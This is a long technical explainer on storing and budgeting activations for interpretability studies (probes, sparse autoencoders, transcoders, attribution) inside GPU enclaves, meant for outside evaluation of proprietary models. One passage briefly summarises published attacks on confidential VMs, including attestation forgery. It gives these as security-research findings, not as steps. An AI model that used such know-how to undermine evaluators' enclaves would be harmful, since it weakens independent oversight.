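# Memory and storage for activation-level interpretability inside GPU enclaves

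## What activation-level interpretability stores and what a GPU enclave protects

Activation-level interpretability studies a neural network through the numbers it computes while it runs. With a language model, researchers record intermediate results as the model processes a prompt and produces an answer. They then look for structure in these results, such as a direction that tracks whether a statement is true or a few components that together produce a reply. The recordings can take up terabytes to petabytes. They are also sensitive because they come from a model whose weights, the learned numbers that define it, may be among its owner's most valuable property.

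A GPU enclave is a hardware setup that prevents a machine's operator from reading the memory of a program running on it. A model's owner can use one to let outsiders study the model's internals without giving them the weights. The enclave also restricts where recorded activations can be sent and how fast, which makes storing them harder than on an ordinary cluster.

### One token's path through a transformer

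Nearly all large language models are transformers. Our example has a trillion parameters, 61 layers and a hidden width of 7,168. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table to get a vector of 7,168 numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block compares the current token with earlier ones, using vectors called queries and keys, and brings in information from the tokens that match, using vectors called values. The MLP block then processes the current token alone, with a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and another matrix multiplication. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so if $h$ is the current token's residual vector, a layer computes $h \leftarrow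 h + \mathrm{Attention}(h)$ and then $h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$, where attention also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. After layer 61, a final matrix converts $h$ into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those scores.

An activation is a vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one point in the network. A site is a place in the network where a researcher records activations, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the output of layer 20's MLP. In a 61-layer model, recording the residual stream after every layer gives 61 vectors, about 437,000 numbers, for each token. An ordinary chat service keeps only the attention keys and values (the KV cache), so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens, and soon overwrites the rest.

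### What the methods take in and leave behind

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations. Training it requires activations from a site and labels for them, such as "this answer was made up". Once trained, a linear probe on the example model consists of only 7,168 weights and an offset. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list measuring hallucination rates as one use of probes.

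A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are the dictionary entries, and almost all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that many latents stand for something a person can name. Training requires no labels, but it does require a very large number of activations. It produces two matrices, each of which would hold about 7 billion numbers for a dictionary of a million latents. The trained SAE can reduce each activation to a short list of active latents and their strengths.

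A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes, so it is trained on paired MLP inputs and outputs. Training a transcoder also produces a dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so training it requires activations from many layers for the same token.

Attribution estimates how much each internal component contributed to an output. It takes a prompt and a measure $m$ of the output, such as the difference in logits between a right and a wrong answer, and produces a score for each component. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from a different prompt and reruns the model to measure the change in $m$, repeating this for every component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all of these changes together, each as $(a' - a)\cdot \partial m/\partial a$. The scores take little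 memory to store, but computing them takes a lot because the backward pass that produces the gradients uses activations from the whole forward pass.

For probes and attribution, at least, most of the data is intermediate and the final result is small. This matters to an owner who would never release raw activations but might release a table of scores.

### Why an owner might allow it

None of these methods works through a chat interface. Tlaie and Farrell sort access to a model into four levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs; grey-box access adds some internals, such as hidden activations; "de facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters; and white-box access is complete. They argue that outside evaluators need more than black-box access because a model may behave differently from one deployment to the next,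 and no set of test prompts covers every case. They also concede that risk is hard to judge without knowing how the model is used, so examining its internals is not enough to assess the risk.

Model owners sometimes give evaluators the weights for high-stakes work, including activation probing, but according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), those evaluators tend to have deep ties to the company. An enclave could extend de facto white-box access to people the owner has less reason to trust, while keeping the weights on infrastructure the owner has chosen. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, names interpretability research as a relevant use but works out a design only for inference.

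The reviewer also needs to keep the test questions secret, because if they leak into a model's training data, later scores on them mean little. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) points out that without an enclave, either the reviewer has to hand over the prompts or the developer has to hand over the weights.

### How the enclave works

An enclave, often called a "trusted execution environment" in the technical literature, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. On NVIDIA systems, it has a CPU half and a GPU half.

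The CPU half is a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way out to RAM and decrypts it on its way back. The hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, never holds the key.

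The GPU half of the enclave is an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, which encrypts its traffic with the CPU. When it boots in this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of its memory and establishes session keys with the driver inside the confidential VM. It also disables its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

Attestation links the enclave's CPU and GPU halves and lets a remote party trust them by providing a signed hardware report of what software was loaded. As the confidential VM starts, each layer of software takes a cryptographic hash of the next one before passing control to it. The CPU signs the collected hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The party checking the report supplies a fresh random number to include in it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, and compares the hashes with the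 ones it expects. The GPU produces its own report, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run on the GPU only after its attestation succeeds.

The model's owner can use the same check to control access to its decryption key. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to an environment whose report matches the expected hashes. If someone has altered the recording code in the measured software, the hashes differ and the weights stay encrypted.

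A matching hash shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login server with the firewall off, so an administrator can log in and change the code after the report has gone out. Somebody has to read the software first, and ideally rebuild it from source to confirm that it gives the same hash.

### What is encrypted and what is in the clear

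The protection depends on where the data is and, in one respect, on whether the GPU is from the Hopper generation (the H100) or the newer Blackwell generation (the B200).

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | In the clear | Encrypted |
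| GPU compute units and GPU memory | In the clear, behind access control | In the clear, behind access control |

The NVLink row is important for a trillion-parameter model because such a model has to be split across several GPUs, which pass activations to one another throughout every forward pass. On Hopper, someone who could tap those links could read the activations being studied.

Sources disagree about the last row. GPU memory (HBM) is the fast memory in the GPU package that holds weights and working data. *CloakLM* (2026) describes it as plaintext on both generations, with hardware controlling who may read it, because encryption would slow every access to the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell B100 encrypts HBM, but no cloud provider offered B100s in confidential mode when the paper was written. It is safer to plan for plaintext HBM. To exploit it physically,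 an attacker would have to open the package and probe the memory. Gu and colleagues exclude this attack from the threat model because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Plaintext inside the package is convenient for the researcher. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared B200s with confidential mode on and off and found almost no overhead in computation itself, but overhead does arise when data moves.

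### What the trials have shown

Memory encryption keeps the machine's operator out of a confidential VM, but it does not protect an owner's and a researcher's secrets from each other when both are inside the same VM. In the trials so far, the enclave has therefore run only code that both sides have accepted. Each side checks the attestation report, uploads its own asset and reviews the other side's program.

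In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran an evaluation in a single H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets in, executing the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, by Beers and Toner (2025), gives a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation.

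The trial was far from frontier scale. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter example is more than 600 times its size. Beers and Toner think the foundational research problems are solved and that the largest models still need significant engineering. OpenMined's team, however, wanted research on whether the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster of enclaves might reveal facts about the model. Both assets in the trial were public, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial protected nothing confidential.

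A second pilot, in 2026, ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against unreleased safety prompts in an enclave with one 80 GB H100. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's inference code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the report, the evaluators still had to take a fair amount on trust.

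Both trials sent prompts in and took outputs back, without recording activations or computing gradients. Interpretability makes the approval step harder, because code that can copy an activation out of layer 20 may well be able to copy that layer's weights too.

### Attacks on the hardware

Enclave protection can be broken. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech placed a device called an interposer between the CPU and its memory and extracted keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can run AI workloads that appear protected but aren't. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against memory-bus interposers among NVIDIA's design goals, so the design was meant to stop this kind of attack.

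More attacks followed in 2026. DDRop combines control of the server with an interposer to replay stale encrypted data on Intel and AMD machines, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that expose data in AMD's confidential VMs. Mior can also forge attestation reports, which is especially serious when the release of the key to the weights depends on them.

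How much this matters depends on who runs the machine. If the model's owner runs the enclave in its own data center, only the reviewer's secret test data is at risk, since the owner already has the weights. In a third party's cloud, both the weights and the test data are at risk.

### Four places for the data

Inside these limits, the data from a study can sit in four places.

- GPU memory is the fastest, and computation there runs at normal speed. Activations have to share it with the weights and the KV cache.
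- Confidential VM memory is server RAM under the CPU's encryption. Data from the GPU reaches it only through an encrypted transfer, by way of staging areas called bounce buffers.
- An encrypted disk holds data that software inside the confidential VM has encrypted before writing it. The operator can copy or delete the files but cannot read them, and neither can the researcher if the key existed only in the enclave and the enclave has shut down.
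- Outside the enclave the hardware protects nothing, so what goes there is whatever the owner agrees to release: a probe's weights, perhaps, or a table of attribution scores.

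## Estimating how much data a study will produce

A researcher can work out how much data a study will produce before running anything. For most activations it takes one multiplication:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{sites} \times \text{hidden width} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

The token count should include the model's output as well as the prompts, which makes a big difference for a model that reasons at length before it replies. Each value takes 4 bytes in fp32 and 2 bytes in fp16 or bf16.

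The running example has the dimensions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's published configuration, *Kimi K2 Base*, lists 61 layers, a residual-stream width of 7,168 and 64 attention heads. At 16 bits per value, one residual-stream vector takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes, and the vectors from all 61 layers take 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB, per token. A billion tokens produce 14.3 TB of activations at one layer and about 874 TB across all 61. The text of those tokens takes only 4 GB, at 4 bytes per token.

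The formula does not include the number of parameters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model with the same 61 layers and width of 7,168 as the trillion-parameter example, so it would produce the same amount of residual-stream data. Moonshot's newer model, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers but the same width, so it would produce 1.33 MB per token.

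Some sites are wider than the residual stream, so the estimate for them uses the site's width instead of the hidden width. In most layers of Kimi K2, each token passes through eight of 384 small MLPs, called experts, plus one that all tokens share. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so recording the neurons in all nine produces 18,432 values per token per layer, about two and a half times as many as the residual vector.

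### Checking the formula against real projects

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, which has a hidden width of 4,096, so a 16-bit vector takes 8,192 bytes. For 1.28 billion tokens at one layer the formula gives 10.5 TB. That is 9.54 TiB in binary units, exactly the figure in the paper. (A TiB is about 10% larger than a TB, and a PiB about 13% larger than a PB, which is enough to matter when ordering disks.)

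Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, allows a check at a much larger scale. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, recorded activations at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 PiB of activations to disk in total, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announcement compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

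Gemma Scope stored activations as 32-bit values. Gemma 2 9B has a hidden width of 3,584, so each vector took 14,336 bytes, which happens to be the size of a 16-bit vector in the running example. For eight billion tokens at one site, the formula gives 104 TiB, and the paper reports about 100. For all three sites in each of the 42 layers of the 9B model and the 26 layers of the 2B model (width 2,304), the formula gives just under 18 PiB, and the paper reports about 17. The rest of the 20 PiB total came from the 16-billion-token runs, the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens.

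Lieberum and colleagues chose to store this much because they wanted to be able to retrain SAEs at will, and they estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. *Llama Scope* (2024) did not have the storage or disk speed for this, so it generated activations during training and discarded them after use. A study that works this way still produces the full total, but it only has to hold a buffer at any moment.

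The formula also helps catch underestimates. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncompressed cache for a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B at about 20 TB for 300 million tokens. With 16 layers and a width of 2,048, one 16-bit vector per layer comes to 19.7 TB. But a transcoder learns from MLP inputs and outputs, two vectors per layer, so anyone doing a similar run should plan for 40 TB unless they know they can skip one of the two.

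### Attention patterns and sparse codes

An attention pattern is a table of weights showing how strongly each token draws on each other token. Every attention head produces its own table, so for a prompt of $n$ tokens the size is

$$\text{bytes} = n^2 \times \text{heads} \times \text{layers} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

In the running example, the attention patterns for an 8,192-token prompt take $8{,}192^2 \times 64 \times 61 \times 2$ bytes, or about 524 GB. The residual stream for the same prompt, at every layer, takes 7.2 GB. Patterns take more space than the residual stream once a prompt exceeds 112 tokens, and a prompt that fills Kimi K2's 128K-token context would produce about 134 TB of patterns. Since a token can't attend to later tokens, almost half of each pattern is zeros. Leaving those out nearly halves the storage, but it still grows with the square of the prompt length.

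This calculation changes for newer designs such as Kimi K3, in which only 24 of the 93 layers use full attention. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as carrying a fixed-size state regardless of prompt length. With 96 heads in each of the 24 full-attention layers, an 8,192-token prompt produces about 309 GB of attention patterns, well below the figure for the smaller Kimi K2.

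Most of the weights in an attention pattern are close to zero. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that a very small number of tokens receive the vast majority of the attention. A researcher could therefore keep only the 32 largest weights in each row, using 2 bytes for each weight and 2 for its position, and reduce the 524 GB to about 4 GB. This works less well for heads that spread their attention widely, because 32 weights may cover only a small share of it.

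The model itself can also be trained towards sparser attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to a Llama 3.2 1B model with an 8,192-token context and left about 0.4% of attention links active, with almost no change on two retrieval tests. This doesn't help a reviewer who has to examine the model as its owner deploys it. Many studies avoid the problem by using short contexts, which the same paper notes are typical in interpretability research. At 1,024 tokens, the attention patterns take 8.2 GB per prompt.

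The size of a sparse code, the short list of active latents that a trained SAE produces for each token, depends on how many latents are active and hardly at all on the hidden width. With a dictionary of a million latents, each active latent needs a 4-byte index and a 2-byte strength, so 100 active latents take 600 bytes, about 24 times less than the 14,336 bytes of the full activation vector. A billion tokens at one layer then take 0.6 TB instead of 14.3 TB. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents or fewer, a 2-byte index is enough, and the codes are about 36 times smaller than the full activations.

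A hundred active latents per token is a realistic number. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 3 with targets between 10 and 150 active latents. The codes lose information, though. When Koriagin and colleagues trained an SAE that settled at about 100 active latents per token, it explained 76% of the variance in Llama's activations. Anyone who keeps only the codes loses the other 24% and can't later train a different SAE on it.

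### Ways to shrink the total

**Saving activations from fewer sites** is the simplest cut, and it reduces storage in exact proportion. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3, but for crosscoders, which are SAEs that read several layers together, they used only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Four layers of the running example would take 57 TB per billion tokens instead of 874 TB. The same idea works for image generators. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) kept 6 of the 50 steps in which a diffusion model refines a picture, and needed 48 GiB instead of 409 GiB. The researcher loses the layers or steps in between. With four layers, a researcher can tell that a representation changed between layers 30 and 40, but not which layer changed it, and can't train a cross-layer transcoder that has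 to cover the whole model.

**Sampled tokens.** A probe often needs only the last token of a prompt or a few tokens from each answer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares storage for several hallucination detectors on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, one detector needs 532 to 608 GB when it keeps 100 tokens per answer and 106 to 122 GB when it keeps 20. The paper's own method reduces each answer to a fixed-size summary and needs 29 to 33 GB.

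Sampling is riskier when nobody knows in advance what to look for. If a feature appears with probability $p$ on each token, a random sample of $U$ tokens misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature on one token in a million, a sample of a million tokens misses it 37% of the time. This is only a rough guide because, as Koriagin and colleagues point out, tokens from the same document are not independent. For SAE training, Koriagin and colleagues found that reusing a smaller set of activations several times cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss.

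Storing activations in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data, and if the model already computes in bf16, storing bf16 loses nothing. Below 16 bits, the details of the method matter a lot. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) stored the same GPT-2 activations in thirteen formats, trained a new SAE on each, and counted how many of the original SAE's features reappeared. This count means little without a baseline because SAE training is so unstable. Changing one value in a million by the smallest possible step was enough to lose 30% of the features. Yeung therefore retrained on unchanged data with a different random seed, and only 23% of the features reappeared, so any format that preserves more than that does less damage than a change of seed.

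The table gives Yeung's results for GPT-2 and the corresponding storage for the running example. "Standardized" means that Yeung first rescaled the vector's coordinates so that they all had the same average and spread.

| Format | One layer, a billion tokens | Original features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 14.3 TB | 59% |
| 8-bit, plain | 7.2 TB | 47% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 3.6 TB | 38% |
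| 4-bit, plain | 3.6 TB | 16% |
| New seed, no compression | – | 23% |

Plain 4-bit storage fails because it uses one scale for the whole vector, and a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Most of the 16 available levels go to covering those few, so the ordinary coordinates have to share the levels that remain. Standardizing fixes this at the same file size. Probes were affected similarly. Plain 4-bit storage lowered their accuracy by about 6 percentage points on two text-classification tasks, while a standardized 4-bit format with an added rotation made almost no difference. Yeung also tried two methods of cutting the number of coordinates from 768 to 256. Both kept at most 8% of the features, far fewer than a change of seed does.

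These results come from GPT-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and the percentages changed with nearly every setting, although the ranking stayed the same. The outlier problem seems likely in a trillion-parameter model too, since plain 4-bit storage did even worse on Pythia than on GPT-2. But the 38% figure should not be assumed to apply at that scale, so a team planning to store hundreds of terabytes at 4 bits should first run the same comparison on a small sample. Draye and colleagues used 8-bit values plus a general-purpose compressor, zstd, and report files up to 3.6 times smaller with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

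Lossless compression restores activations bit for bit, but the savings are modest. A bf16 value has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for its rough size, and seven mantissa bits for its digits. *LEXI* (Sun, Kanani and colleagues, 2026) found that the exponents carry only about 3 bits of information, because most activations are of similar size, while the mantissa bits are close to random. Each value therefore still needs about 11 of its 16 bits, so no method that compresses exponents alone can do much better than a ratio of 1.45. *LEXI* reached 1.39 on activations and caches, which would reduce the example's 874 TB to about 630 TB. *SplitZip* (2026) measured between 2.89 and 3.59 bits of information in the exponents of KV caches from several model families, so the limit doesn't seem specific to one model.

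The fp16 format, with five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, is less compressible, and Yeung got a compression ratio of only 1.08 with zstd. Larger lossless savings are possible where many values are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this for MLP neurons with ReLU, a function that turns every negative input into zero, and reports about 30% less memory per token when training two such models. Kimi K2 uses SwiGLU instead, which rarely gives exact zeros, so this method would not work for it.

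**Summaries.** If the question concerns averages, the researcher can add up activations as they appear, without storing the individual vectors. The mean activation for each class of prompt takes 28,672 bytes per layer at 32 bits. The full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together, takes 206 MB per layer, however many tokens it summarizes. Means and covariances are enough to find the direction that separates two classes, or the directions in which activations vary most.

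Summary statistics are not enough to train an SAE or to re-examine a single prompt that behaved strangely. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) stores a running count and mean for each neuron for every concept under study, but keeps per-prompt records for only 31 concepts. Those records took 147 GB, and keeping them for every concept would have taken 890 GB. Someone has to choose the 31 concepts before seeing the results. On an ordinary cluster, a bad choice means another run, but in an enclave it may also require asking the owner to approve new code.

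### Typical studies

The sizes below are for the running example, stored at 16 bits without compression, with each recorded vector counted at the hidden width. Attribution studies that store gradients need the same amount of space again for each site.

| Study | What it records | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on 500 prompts | Last token, one layer | 7.2 MB |
| The same probe, compared across layers | Last token, 61 layers | 437 MB |
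| Detector for made-up answers, 10,000 answers | 100 tokens per answer, 4 layers | 57 GB |
| Search for examples of known latents, a billion tokens | Sparse codes with 100 active latents, one layer | 0.6 TB |
| Attention study, 100 prompts of 1,024 tokens | Full patterns, 64 heads, 61 layers | 0.8 TB |
| One SAE, a billion tokens | Residual stream, one layer | 14.3 TB |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 300 million tokens | MLP inputs and outputs, 61 layers | 525 TB |
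| SAE suite, 8 billion tokens | Three sites per layer, 61 layers | 21 PB |

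## Fitting the model and the research data into GPU memory

The probes and the detector for made-up answers in the table above produce so little data that it fits in GPU memory alongside the model. The SAE and transcoder runs produce too much, so the researcher has to process their activations in pieces small enough to fit in the free GPU memory. On an ordinary cluster, a team that runs short of GPU memory would use the CPU's memory or add a server. Both are slow inside an enclave, so it helps to work out the memory budget before asking the owner for machine time.

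### What has to fit

GPU memory has to hold the model's weights, the KV cache, the serving software's workspace, buffers for recorded activations, and whatever else the research method needs.

The weights usually take up the most memory. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so the trillion-parameter example needs about 1,000 GB. The model uses only a few of its experts for any one token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

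The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. Kimi K2 compresses each token's keys and values to 576 numbers per layer, or about 70 KB per token at 16 bits and 9.2 GB for a full 128K-token context. If it stored full keys and values for all 64 heads, the same context would take about 262 GB.

These figures also depend on how the GPUs divide the work. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and all the GPUs work on every token together. The compressed cache can't be sliced by attention head, so each GPU keeps a full copy. Each GPU also has a full copy of the residual stream, so a recorder that saves it from every GPU will store eight identical copies on an eight-GPU system. The alternative is data-parallel attention, in which each GPU runs attention for its own requests while the experts are spread across all the GPUs. This stores each token's cache once,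 but every GPU needs all of the attention weights, about 6 GB at 8 bits in the running example.

The workspace holds temporary results, messages between GPUs and recorded CUDA graphs. Its peak size depends on the largest batch. Research can raise that peak unexpectedly, because a study that scores every token in a prompt needs logits for all of them, while a chat service needs logits only for the last token. With Kimi K2's vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, the logits for an 8,192-token prompt take 5.4 GB at 32 bits per logit.

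Capture buffers hold recorded activations until the researcher's code uses them or moves them elsewhere. The interpretability method also needs memory, and the amount varies widely. A linear probe takes about 29 KB, while covariance matrices for all 61 layers take 12.5 GB. An SAE with a million latents takes 29 GB at 16 bits, and several times that during training. Attribution needs memory for the backward pass.

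Serving software often reserves most of the free GPU memory before any research code runs. After Asad and Grunseid loaded a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a B200, about 156 GB of the GPU's memory was in use. The weights account for only 60 to 70 GB of that, and most of the rest is presumably reserved for the KV cache. Unless the researcher first lowers the software's memory share in the settings, capture buffers will have little room.

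### How much memory there is

The table shows how much GPU memory remains on a standard eight-GPU server after loading the weights. The B200 figure is the usable memory that Asad and Grunseid measured, and the other figures are nominal capacities.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | Eight GPUs | Left after 744B at 8 bits | Left after 744B at 16 bits | Left after 1T at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
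| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 384 GB | Does not fit | 128 GB |
| B200 | 183 GB | 1,464 GB | 720 GB | Does not fit | 464 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,560 GB | 816 GB | 1,304 GB |

Nearly all of the demand for GPU memory comes from the model and the study's data, and confidential mode itself takes very little. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves 700 MB on a B200 when it starts, regardless of the workload. That is less than 0.4% of the GPU's memory, and the reported usable total is 183 GB with confidential mode on or off. They still advise counting it when comparing KV cache sizes between the two modes, because serving software sizes the cache as a fraction of available memory.

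### A worked example

The weights of a 744-billion-parameter model need 1,488 GB at 16 bits, which is more than eight H200s can hold and 24 GB more than eight B200s can. At 8 bits the weights need 744 GB, leaving 384 GB free on the eight H200s. If the model has the same number of layers and the same width as the running example, 384 GB would hold residual-stream activations for 26.8 million tokens at one layer, or about 439,000 tokens at all 61.

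That is before anything else is loaded. The budget below assumes data-parallel attention, 32 simultaneous requests of 32,768 tokens each, and 10 GB of workspace per GPU. It also assumes that an H200 loses the same 700 MB as a B200.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Memory on eight H200s | 1,128 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 744 GB |
| Seven extra copies of the attention weights | 43 GB |
| Confidential-mode reservation | 6 GB |
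| KV cache | 74 GB |
| Workspace | 80 GB |
| **Left for capture buffers and the method** | **181 GB** |

The remaining 181 GB can hold activations for 12.6 million tokens at one layer, or for 207,000 tokens at every layer. With plain tensor parallelism, the KV cache alone would take 590 GB because each GPU would keep its own copy, and the run wouldn't fit.

These buffers fill quickly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 2,500 output tokens per second from a 229-billion-parameter model on eight confidential B200s. At that speed, the all-layer buffer would fill in 83 seconds and the one-layer buffer in 84 minutes. Recording the prompts too would fill them sooner. A larger model on H200s would probably generate tokens more slowly, but a billion-token study at one layer would still fill the buffer about 80 times.

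The trillion-parameter example does not fit on this server. Its weights leave 128 GB, but the other items add up to 203 GB before the study records anything. Eight B200s would leave 261 GB after the same deductions. Eight B300s would leave about 1,100 GB, enough for 1.26 million tokens at every layer.

### Why CPU memory and extra servers don't help much

Data that won't fit on the GPU usually goes to the server's CPU memory first. In confidential mode, each GPU exchanges data with the CPU at only about 10 GB/s, roughly a fifth of the normal speed. Moving one gigabyte takes about 100 milliseconds, while a decoding step took 12 to 22 milliseconds in one of Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests. Anything the model needs at every step therefore has to stay on the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid advise against keeping experts or the KV cache in CPU memory. Recorded activations are better suited to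 CPU memory because they only have to be transferred once.

Adding a second server introduces a different limit, the speed of transfers between servers. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA (2025) lists it as incompatible with confidential mode in its August 2025 release notes. So the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU, crossing the slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU at both ends.

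The slowdown from using multiple servers depends on how the model is split. Tensor parallelism combines results about twice per layer, or 122 times in one pass through the running example, which would be very slow between servers. Pipeline parallelism could put the first 30 layers on one server and the other 31 on the next, so each token's residual vector crosses only once. For an 8,192-token prompt, that is 117 MB, which takes about 12 milliseconds at each end, plus the network transfer time. This should be tolerable for research, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, so a team should time them on the actual machines before relying on this estimate. The owner also has to attest two enclaves instead of one.

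A standard called TDISP can remove the detour through the CPU. It lets a device join the enclave and use the enclave's memory directly, with encryption built into the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. For direct transfers between servers, the network card must support it too. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system.

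### Several GPUs in one server

Within a single server, the GPUs can still exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-computing software on Kubernetes, a system for managing cloud workloads, require every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU job to run in one confidential VM that has all of the server's GPUs. A team using this software therefore can't keep the research code away from the weights by putting the model on six GPUs in one VM and the analysis on two in another.

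Hopper's multi-GPU setting, called Protected PCIe, puts eight GPUs and their four switches in one confidential VM and leaves the links between them unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's 2025 notes, this setting can't replace its encryption keys during a run. If a long run uses up the supply of one-time values for encrypting CPU–GPU transfers, those transfers fail and the VM has to restart, losing any activations held only in GPU memory.

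The same notes limited Blackwell to one B200 per confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now gives the limit for B200 and B300 servers as eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink, so advice based on the one-GPU limit is out of date. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports eight-GPU B200 systems working with driver version 590.

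The encryption reduces bandwidth somewhat. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth when dedicated copy hardware handled them and about 18% when the GPU's compute units did. They report a 10% loss for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine or exchange results, but the speeds they list imply 13 to 16%. Small writes slowed more, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

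That delay may come mainly from a fixed setup time in the GPU's firmware rather than from encryption. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, compared eight H200s with eight B300s. Confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange on the H200s, even though they don't encrypt NVLink, and 10 to 15 on the B300s. Verma and Drean attribute this to the firmware setup. For large transfers, the H200s kept 94% of their normal bandwidth and the B300s 89%. With 122 exchanges per pass, the setup time alone would add roughly 1 to 2 milliseconds in the running example, however much data moves.

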